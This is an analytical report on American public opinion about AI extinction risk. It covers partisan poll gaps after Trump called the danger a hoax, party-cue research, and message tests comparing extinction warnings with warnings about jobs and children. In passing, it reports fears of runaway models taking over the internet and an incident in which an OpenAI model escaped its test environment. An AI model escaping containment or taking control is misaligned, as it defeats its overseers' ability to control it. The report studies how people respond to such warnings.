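The right and the left agree at the top of the table, but less so further down. In the first three rows combined, 61% of the right and 72% of the left saw at least a moderate risk. That 11-point gap is nearly as large as the 14-point gap over a pause. If about 700 respondents had voted for each candidate, chance could shift either gap by about five points, so this poll is weak evidence that people who agree about the danger disagree about the remedy.

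The AI Policy Institute, which describes its work as educating policymakers and the public, ran its own poll and found almost no gap between the parties. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the answers of 1,007 likely voters surveyed on June 10 and 11. An "off switch" for the most powerful systems was supported by 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. Similarly, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans said companies should wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The sample included only about 339 Republicans, so the five-point gap on the off switch could be due to chance.

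Such questions are easy to agree with, because they mention no drawbacks and few people would object to an off switch. The institute's forced-choice questions are more informative. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, but preferred the same ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for banning a local data center fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data center with safety rules instead of one without. That 19-point drop is larger than the widest gap between the parties in the report, which was 11 points, over export controls. An advocate can therefore get strong or weak support for a ban by choosing which alternative to offer.

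The institute's sample is also a reason for caution. The institute found far more concern among people aged 65 and over (73%) than among those under 35 (41%). In Pew's survey the same month, the gap was much smaller, with 59% of the oldest group concerned and 55% of adults under 30. The institute used volunteer web panels and surveyed likely voters, while Pew used a standing panel meant to represent all adults.

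People who are equally afraid of AI can reasonably support different policies. Suppose two voters both think there is a one-in-five chance that AI will destroy humanity. One might support an American pause because she expects it to give researchers time to find a solution. The other might oppose it because he expects China to carry on and reach superintelligence first, with less care.

Many Trump voters seem to think this way. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quoted Politico's finding that Americans were split on whether to accept falling behind to reduce the risk, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Similarly, when the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September, Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats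 put more on the environment (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the same AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too quickly. Yet similar shares of both parties, about eight in ten adults overall, wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. The phrase "human control" doesn't specify a method, so respondents could each imagine one they liked. A Democrat might picture a federal regulator, and a Republican might picture an American company overseen by a strong president.

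### September 2026

The month's argument began inside the industry. In a post on leaving Anthropic, Coxon claimed that people who build these models privately think AI could be capable of killing everyone by the end of the decade, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a call for AI companies to slow down. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he argued that AI might otherwise advance faster than people's ability to control it. He feared that a swarm of runaway models could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also favored a slower pace.

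Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, proposed a bill that month to ban the development of superintelligence. Trump rejected the idea, saying America should lead the AI race.

Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that Trump published three posts on September 14, calling himself the nation's "Hoax Buster" in one of them. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and compared the alarm to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Around the same time, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump opens poll proposing new name for artificial intelligence*.

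The next day Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. He also called the president's ignorance of the subject embarrassing, so a Republican in the audience would have heard him attack their party's leader while appealing to both sides.

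In his September 14 posts, Trump had invited his followers to see the warnings as another attack on him. On September 19 he blamed the "Radical Left Dumocrats", listing "the decimation, or destruction, of AI" among their hoaxes. He said it had begun with data centers, and promised an AI Force and an AI czar.

*Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) compared this with a New York Times and Siena College poll of 1,503 likely voters, in which 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building data centers for AI. Some Republican politicians did not follow Trump either. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said the data center companies had dug their own grave. Senators Josh Hawley and Jon Husted began efforts that week to address worries about data centers and data security, according to the Romanian outlet Gândul.

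Trump met technology leaders at the White House on September 29 and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. By October 21 he had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). He had called the catastrophe a hoax, but he named a government project after superintelligence, which campaigners feared.

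### Polls after the posts

Pollsters soon found wider gaps than Pew had in June. In a poll for The Economist, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In October ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about several possible consequences of AI, and 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans called human extinction a "high risk".

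| Dates in 2026 | Who ran or paid for the poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 10–11 | AI Policy Institute | Companies should show control before building AI smarter than humans | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| June 22–28 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| September 13–15 | Politico, through Public First | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
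| September 18–21 | The Economist and YouGov | Risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| September 24–28 | Associated Press and NORC | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| October 9–13 | ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The larger gaps in the last column all come after Trump's posts, but the table doesn't show whether the posts changed Republicans' views. Each row uses a different question, and the Politico row sorts people by vote instead of party. A question with a strong answer such as "very serious" may separate the parties more than one with a mild answer, whenever it is asked. To measure the effect of the posts, a pollster would have to repeat one question just before and just after them.

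The parties also differed on AI before September. In April, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavorably, according to Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026). An even earlier Fox News poll found that Democrats and liberals favored slower development more than Republicans and conservatives did. Trump could have contributed to those gaps too, because he had promoted AI since the first days of his second term, when he announced Stargate, a $500 billion investment venture.

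The October poll does show the limits of Trump's influence. A month after he had called the danger a hoax, 54% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 80% of Democrats. ABC News reported that 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement, about six in ten of the party, approved of how he was handling AI, but only 49% of other Republicans did.

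Neither party has gained much from the issue. In the same poll, 26% of Americans chose the Democrats as the party they trusted to handle AI, 19% chose the Republicans and 49% chose neither. The two parties had been about even in April.

### The charge of moral panic

Sociologists use "moral panic" to mean public alarm out of proportion to a threat, usually spread by the press and by people who present themselves as society's defenders. Trump's hoax posts are a crude accusation of moral panic, and the Pentagon official who spoke of a "doom loop" that week made a milder one.

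The skeptics' more careful argument, as the AI Policy Institute summarizes it, is that AI is already speeding up drug discovery, widening access to legal and medical expertise, and letting small firms do what only large ones could. They argue that rules written out of fear would give up those gains and help China. The polls offer skeptics some support. Liberals and conservatives have seen the same advances in AI since 2023, but only liberals have become more afraid of extinction, which looks more like politics than a response to evidence. Voters also don't act as if they believe what they tell pollsters, since few of those who expect extinction in the poll Jain reported rank AI among their main issues.

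The first of these points applies equally in reverse. If the danger has grown since 2023, liberals responded to it and conservatives failed to, perhaps because their president was praising the technology. The pattern suggests politics affects who believes the warning, but it would look the same whether the warning was true or false.

Some evidence from Britain goes against the second point. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four adults there told the polling firm Opinium they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Most had only cut back, and people may exaggerate such things, but they at least claimed to have given something up.

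Showing that alarm is out of proportion requires knowing the size of the danger, which the two sides dispute. For a campaigner, the charge of alarmism matters mainly because of who makes it. A Republican who hears "hoax" from Trump learns the party leader's position as well as his view of the evidence.

### How party cues work

A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand, which followers use to form their own view. Most people have no time to study AI policy, but they can quickly and reasonably guess that a party they trust on taxes and crime is right about AI too. A cue from the other party can have the opposite effect. For example, a Republican voter who knows nothing else about a bill may turn against it on hearing that Sanders wrote it.

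Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) is the classic demonstration that party endorsements can outweigh a policy's content. Cohen showed American students either a generous welfare plan or a harsh one. Students who weren't told the parties' positions judged the plan by its content, and liberals preferred the generous one. Among students who were told which party backed the plan, liberals supported even the harsh version if Democrats did, and conservatives supported even the generous one if Republicans did. These students still thought the plan's content had persuaded them.

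A cue can influence only people who hear it, so the political scientist John Zaller expected partisan divisions to appear first among committed partisans who follow politics closely. Pew's results fit this fairly well, since liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans changed their views while moderates did not.

Climate change is the precedent that worries people who warn about AI. In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of concern and looked for what predicted changes in it. The state of the economy and cues from politicians mattered most. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and efforts to spread scientific information had very little. Because their measure covers the public as a whole, it doesn't show how the parties diverged.

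Merkley and Stecula (2021) took up that question in *Party Cues in the News* by analyzing decades of news coverage. They found that messages from leading Democrats were more common in the coverage, and that Republican voters' skepticism about climate change grew in response to them. On this account, many Republicans learned that climate change was a Democratic cause and reacted against it. The more usual explanation is that Republican politicians and fossil fuel companies taught Republican voters to doubt the science. Both studies follow trends over time, so some unmeasured factor could have influenced both politicians and voters.

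The same mechanism may be at work with AI, but among liberals, who may have reacted against a technology they had come to associate with Trump and the billionaires around him. If Trump's followers had caused the gap in YouGov's polling by taking their cue from him, conservatives' fear of extinction should have fallen, but it barely moved. Liberals may also have worried about jobs. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75% in two years, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 68%.

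The other side can shift its position on AI even if a party leader never mentions it. A Democratic senator who champions a ban may win over some Democrats but also give Republicans the impression that the ban isn't for them. Bannon's presence beside Sanders was one way to weaken that impression.

Arguments can still persuade people whose party leader takes the other side, however. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*. They showed about 4,500 Americans arguments on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people were told that their leader disagreed, because the two effects seemed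 to add together.

If opinion on AI works the same way, Trump's posts lower Republican support for a pause, but a good argument still raises it from that lower level. Better wording alone probably won't make up the loss, since the advantage of one form of message over another is usually small. However, none of the 24 tests was about AI extinction, and a leader may have more influence over opinion on an unfamiliar subject.

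### Why AI had not divided voters by 2024

Two years before Trump's posts, parties in rich democracies were saying little about AI. To find out why, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran a survey experiment in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Respondents read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation, the pessimistic one predicted lost jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one did some of both.

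Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene. In the group that read nothing, 64% said yes. The pessimistic statement raised that figure by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Every participant could also choose one of three petitions on Change.org, or none. The optimistic and balanced statements each made people about three points less willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization. That conclusion is too broad to apply to warnings, because the pessimistic statement, the only one that resembles a warning, had no significant effect on willingness to sign. About 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only roughly 3% did, and over half of those chose the balanced one.

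The statements also moved people away from their existing views. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised worries about jobs mostly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology, and the results were similar in all three countries. The researchers suggest that parties look for issues that divide the public cleanly, and that AI didn't divide it that way because nobody knew who would win or lose from it.

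The experiment tested political argument without a party label. The politician was fictional, so respondents could not use party loyalty to decide whether to believe the statement, and they moved toward it even when it contradicted their views. The experiment dealt with jobs and automation, so it provides no direct evidence about extinction risk. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared when the team surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later. A quarter of them said they had by then looked up a political leader's position on AI or automation, a cue that is now available in the United States.

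### How to tell leaders from wording

An experiment could separate the effects of wording and party leaders by varying both at once. Researchers would randomly assign Republicans to read either a mild or a blunt warning about superintelligence, and show half of each group Trump's actual statement that the danger is a hoax. Suppose that without the statement 40% are concerned after the mild warning and 43% after the blunt one, and that with it the figures are 30% and 33%. Trump's statement would then lower concern by ten points, and the blunt wording would raise it by three. If the blunt warning did worse than the mild one only among people shown the statement, the effect of wording would depend on whether people had seen it, and campaigners would have to consider party leaders' latest statements when choosing their words.

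The same design needs a cue in the other direction, such as a real warning from Bannon or Hawley. If Republicans agree with whichever Republican they read, leaders are driving their answers. If they follow Trump but ignore Bannon and Hawley, the influence is Trump's alone and may fade when he leaves office. Democrats should read the same statements, because the YouGov figures suggest that Trump might move them more than conservatives.

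Most Republicans have already heard from Trump, so researchers also need to follow the same people over time. If leaders shape concern about AI, it should change soon after they speak, mostly among people who heard them. Following the same people would also rule out that worried conservatives have just stopped calling themselves conservative.

If the partisan gap changes with a question's wording while leaders' positions stay the same, wording contributes to the gap. There is a hint of this in a YouGov survey that asked about "a technology" ending the human race without specifying AI. In that survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were still concerned. The nine-point gap suggests that the parties differ about more than the politically marked term "AI". To find out how much the term adds, a pollster would have to ask both versions in the same week and assign respondents to them at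 random.

Comparing countries offers a further test. Opinium's British respondents heard many of the same warnings, and 55% wanted AI companies to pause or stop developing the most powerful systems, but LBC did not report their answers by party. If British voters on the left and right gave similar answers to YouGov's extinction question while Americans stayed 17 points apart, wording could not be the cause of the American gap, since voters in both countries would have read the same question.

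## Does talk of extinction persuade less than talk of jobs and children?

In one large test, Americans who had to choose between warnings about AI picked lost jobs and harm to children ahead of human extinction. But people who read or hear about extinction become more worried about it, and in at least one experiment they became more willing to regulate AI. Nobody has yet shown which kind of warning gets more people to act, and researchers have published very little on whether the answer is the same for Democrats and Republicans.

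### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test online on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and kept them as close in length as they could. Respondents picked the most and least compelling messages from sets of four. The team weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
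|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second, with little difference between its three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Third, with modest scores | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Mental health | More "least" picks than "most" | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Inequality | More "least" picks than "most" | People aged 25 to 34 |
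| Extinction | Last | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

The 1,063 respondents saw each message about 3,500 times in total, so chance is unlikely to explain why jobs beat extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction does not engage the public effectively and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children.

Their summary says that extinction did worst "across all demographics", which overstates their results. Most groups ranked it last or second to last, but the youngest adults ranked it fourth of six. That exception could be chance, since a sample of this size probably includes little more than 100 people aged 18 to 24. Still, a campaigner planning to speak at universities shouldn't rely on the summary.

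A warning about weapons of mass destruction is also a warning about mass death, yet it ranked above inequality and mental health, which are everyday harms. The children theme also involves death. In focus groups, people kept mentioning Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. So the first part of the psychological case against extinction messages, that reminders of death make people stop listening, doesn't explain this ranking well. Lack of experience explains it better, since people have seen weapons and grieving parents but never an AI takeover. That would also fit the script that Engagious found compelling to both liberals and conservatives, which mentioned catastrophe only after describing a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment.

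Weapons messages did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to a concern with security. If they are right, a Republican who isn't worried about superintelligence might still listen to a warning about terrorists using AI to make a weapon. But they ran the test 11 months before Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Republicans may respond differently to both warnings now.

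Jobs came first, but the focus groups give a reason to doubt that the theme would mobilize people. Participants cared a great deal about work but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position, a response that takes the warning seriously but puts no pressure on legislators. Children came second but may therefore be the better theme for a campaign.

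### What a low rank means

Messages that rank far apart can have nearly equal effects. Suppose a message about jobs would lead six readers in a hundred to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would lead five. Most people who compared the two might still call the one about jobs more compelling. The extinction message would then rank last, even though it would produce only one fewer signature per hundred readers.

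Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One mental health message, about an AI that was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. The other two averaged zero, meaning that people picked them as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style, and that jobs and children did well in every style they tried. But a better writer might have found an extinction message that did well too.

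They had also reached their conclusion before they ran the test. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public on AI, and their paper presents the test as validation of a strategy it has already recommended. This doesn't make the data wrong, but the people who wrote the extinction messages expected them to lose. To their credit, they say that others should test many more messages and run controlled experiments.

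Some evidence counts against their explanation that people engage with what affects their own lives. In the same month, Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, surveyed 403 people about AI. The respondents were more concerned about its effects on society than on themselves. 36% reported low concern about its effects on their own lives, and 35% reported high concern.

Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in their own survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They looked for groups that would be easy to mobilize, and one of the two they recommend is the "World Guardians", who are fairly affluent and socially progressive. World Guardians feel that their own jobs are fairly safe, but they are almost twice as likely as other people to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. They also vote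 and sign petitions at high rates. A warning about humanity's future might work better with them than one about their own jobs.

The team's remaining evidence comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its sentence in May 2023, and even then they were rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered Raine's death. In November 2025, this was fair evidence that warnings of extinction failed to get attention. Ten months later, Coxon's post had spread across the internet and the president was arguing about extinction in public. Neither searches nor page views measure action, but warnings of extinction do now get attention.

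### Studies that measured change

Several studies of whether warnings about extinction change minds had no control group. In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of these dangers, surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. They answered the same questions before and after watching a video or reading an article about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

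Georgiadis also asked people to list and rank events that could cause human extinction. After watching or reading an item, 40% on average moved AI up the list or added it, and 64% did so after the most effective item. These figures probably overstate persuasion, because some people would change their rankings the second time anyway, and Georgiadis didn't subtract those who moved AI down. The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take surveys. A reader of the study warned that 74% of Prolific's users had voted for Joe Biden over Trump, so the results provide little evidence about conservatives.

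Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a smaller pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives. Each read one of four short texts: a summary of experts' fears, an explanation of why AI systems take goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about humans gradually losing control. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophe and about 80% more in favor of federal regulation. The story did best and the explanation of goals worst, but with so few readers the differences could easily be due to chance. Wilson also asked people how much the text had changed their views instead of measuring their views before and after, and people who have just read a warning may say out of politeness that it affected them.

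The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares measured views before and after Soares spoke. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only six percentage points. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. A few people near the middle changing their answers could therefore move the median from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, a jump of 20 points. Of the 89 respondents, 61% gave the same answer both times, 29 people raised their estimate and six lowered it.

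The talk seems to have strengthened existing agreement more than it created new agreement. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% before the talk to 85% afterwards. The newcomers' response is more relevant to the argument about extinction. Those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none of them seems to have been put off by a speaker who told them that everyone would die. But people who avoid thinking about death probably would not have attended.

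A randomized experiment by a master's student at Oxford gives better evidence. The student assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophe, whether from misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk of extinction extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called the risk extremely low was a third of the control group's. The article would have raised estimates even more if readers had found it as credible as the others.

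All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one raised it most, though the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Hope doesn't seem to have been the reason, because people who felt more afraid also supported regulation more. Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would work, and they found the article more believable. But the frightening article did best at winning support for a six-month pause in AI development. So campaigners who want a regulator should probably include an explanation of what it would do, while those who want a pause have less reason to soften the warning.

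The student wrote all three articles, one for each mood, so something other than mood may have made the difference. The student also admits testing too many things without firm predictions. Still, all three articles talked about catastrophe and all three raised support for regulation, which is evidence against the view that such talk puts people off regulation. The student noted that Republicans already saw more risk than Democrats but were less willing to regulate, so a lack of alarm may not explain their reluctance.

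Warnings about everyday harms also change minds. In a 2025 experiment published in *Science Communication*, researchers gave a national sample of about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI, either alone or followed by one of two mock news articles. One article praised what AI would do for health care, jobs, public safety and schools. The other covered the same subjects but warned, for example, that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

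On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's view of AI's effects by 0.80 and their support for developing it by 0.67. It raised support for federal regulation by 0.21, roughly equivalent to one reader in five moving up by one point. The positive article had smaller effects and didn't change support for regulation. People are apparently much easier to persuade that AI is harmful than that the government should do something about it.

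The experiment may overstate these effects because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skim. The groups that read one may therefore have contained a larger share of careful readers than the control group. The negative article also raised several worries at once, so nobody can tell whether jobs or schools had the most influence.

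An earlier American experiment, published in 2021, used a single sentence saying that AI could disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference by themselves. Comparing the three-point difference with the mock article's large effects doesn't show that schools are a better subject than extinction, because the article was about 400 words long and the two experiments used different questions and participants, years apart.

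### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics instead fear that extinction warnings do persuade people, and that those who worry about a speculative disaster will stop caring about biased software, fake pornography and misinformation. They think this suits technology companies, which would rather discuss future systems than the ones they already sell.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

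The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, the headlines also slightly raised the belief that AI could cause present harms. That belief should have fallen if alarm about extinction reduced alarm about present harms.

In the second experiment, though, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of predictions, a few of which would seem to come true by chance, and after they adjusted for this the drop fell just short of statistical significance. It didn't reappear in a third experiment with 4,800 Americans, which they ran partly to check. Together the experiments show no consistent sign of distraction, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title makes, but the largest of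 the three supports the title.

Their results also agree with the message test in one respect. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if the catastrophe is human extinction. Perhaps they found extinction too hard to imagine to rate it higher, or they pictured something less severe.

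This should somewhat reassure campaigners, since a speech that mentions extinction probably won't make its audience forget about jobs. But newspapers, charities and regulators have limited space, money and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that a survey of individuals can't show how these institutions would divide their resources. A minister who sets up an institute for catastrophic risk might spend less on enforcing discrimination law even if voters worry about both.

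### Objections to the 2023 sentence

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked a new group of Americans about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It then sorted the written explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, allowing each answer to count in several categories. The reasons people gave may not be their real ones.

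| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of it, often because it has no feelings | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Many of the people in the first row objected to the comparison with nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Some of them added that AI did need watching, so they might support rules for AI even though they rejected a sentence meant to win support for them. A speaker could avoid this objection by leaving out nuclear war, but the audience might then take the warning to be about something milder than mass death, such as a difficult job market.

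Other people in that row named climate change, which the sentence doesn't mention. Among the disagreeing respondents, 43% of the younger half said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. One reader of the study thought leaving out climate change gave the sentence a right-wing flavor and that it should have been included. Another expected that including it would annoy people on the right without satisfying those on the left, who might feel the comparison made climate change look less important. Nobody seems to have tested either version.

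Most people who said "not yet" didn't explain why a future danger shouldn't concern anyone now. One complained that Siri still couldn't reliably take dictation for a text message. That objection was natural in 2023, but it is harder to defend now that AI systems perform well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Kestin and Soares note. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparations have to start early, which speakers can do without predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

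Very few people dismissed the warning as science fiction, a reaction campaigners often worry about. The survey can't show how many people avoid the subject because it frightens them, since hardly anyone would write that down. It also used an unweighted Prolific sample, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country. The order of the reasons is more reliable than the exact percentages, and it suggests that many doubters need a reason to act now more than they need a more vivid description of the end of the world.

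### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to five groups. One would read about extinction, one about lost jobs, one about harm to children, and one about harm to children and then extinction. The fifth, a control group, would read something unrelated. Each theme would need several texts by different writers, ideally people who share that concern, so that a bad sentence in one text wouldn't make the whole theme look unpersuasive. All the texts should end with the same request. Otherwise a message about children that asks for age limits might persuade more people than a message about extinction that asks for a worldwide ban, just because age limits are easier to accept.

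All participants would then say how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they support particular rules, including limits on superintelligence. Their answers about rules matter most for Trippenbach and colleagues' hope that rules passed to protect children will later be extended to catastrophic risks. If the message about children raised support for age limits but not for testing the most powerful systems, that strategy would depend entirely on what legislators did next.

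Researchers should also offer a real petition and ask the same people a month or two later whether they have contacted a representative or joined a group. Such follow-ups are rare, and in the 2024 experiment with an invented politician, the effects on policy views had disappeared after about two months.

Measuring whether a message makes people act takes a very large sample. In that experiment, only about 3% of people signed a petition. A message that raised this to 4% would give a campaign a third more signatures, but researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. To detect it separately among Democrats and Republicans, with five groups in each party, they would need about 53,000 people. Campaign groups could run a cheaper test by randomly varying the emails they already send and counting who signs, although people on their mailing lists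 are easier to persuade than the public.

A realistic test should also show some participants opposing messages. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI and the environment lowered Americans' support for regulation. AI companies will offer reassurance about jobs and children too. A message that persuades people by itself may be much less persuasive once they have read the reply, and a warning about extinction might lose more or less of its effect than one about jobs.

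Existing data may answer part of this question. In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about their support for AI policies after some had read headlines about extinction and others had read headlines about present harms. Their article focuses on whether one worry displaces the other, but their data are online. If the data include the policy answers, anyone could check which headlines raised support for regulation more, and whether conservatives and liberals responded differently.

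## Which words mark a message as left-wing, and what do they cost?

Whether a campaigner talks about jobs or extinction, their choice of words can suggest which political side they are on. This signal is a word's political coding, and a "left-coded" word is one that people associate with the left. Unlike a party cue, which states a leader's position outright, a coded word leaves listeners to guess the speaker's position. A Republican who hears "equity" at the start of a talk about superintelligence may guess that the speaker is a Democrat and listen less charitably to the rest.

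Campaigners give plenty of advice about which words sound left-wing, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that swaps one word for another in a warning about AI. The evidence comes from the words officials have dropped, a small survey of people's worries, and experiments on climate change, taxes and race. In those experiments, a single word sometimes greatly reduced support among Republicans. More often the wording made little difference, and occasionally it put off the people it was meant to attract.

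### How a word comes to belong to a side

People learn a word's politics partly from who uses it and partly from the subjects that come up alongside it. Someone who hears "equity" mostly from Democrats will expect the next person who says it to be one. People who use the phrase "AI ethics" often go on to discuss racial bias in policing or hiring software, and a conservative who distrusts that discussion may come to distrust the phrase, even though it sounds like something everyone would favor. Opponents can speed this up by attacking the word.

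The term "critical race theory", which names an academic approach that treats racism as part of ordinary laws and institutions, is a well-documented case. In March 2021 Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist, wrote that he and his allies would turn the term "toxic" by attaching unpopular cultural ideas to it. Over the next two and a half years, Republicans in Congress mentioned it in 453 newsletters and Democrats in three.

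In late 2021, researchers asked 19,060 American adults what public schools should teach. They asked a random half about "critical race theory" and the other half about how racism continues to affect American society. Among Republicans, 24% supported lessons on racism's effects and 8% supported critical race theory. Among Democrats, the figures were 73% and 45%.

The label therefore reduced support more among Democrats than among Republicans, which the researchers had not expected. Republicans who heard it were more likely to be opposed. Democrats mostly moved to "neither support nor oppose", probably because they had heard little about the theory from their own politicians. The two descriptions don't mean quite the same thing, so some people may have had good reasons to answer differently. But the result suggests that a word associated with one side can reduce support on that side if only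 the other side talks about it.

### Officials change their vocabulary

In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a Labour government, so conservatives weren't the only ones who saw an advantage in dropping the word "safety".

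In March, Wired reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had rewritten its agreement with outside researchers who worked with the US AI Safety Institute. The agency removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

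In July 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". He told agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and described diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that corrupts AI's answers. In a policy plan issued the same day, the White House recommended removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the standards agency's guide to managing AI risks.

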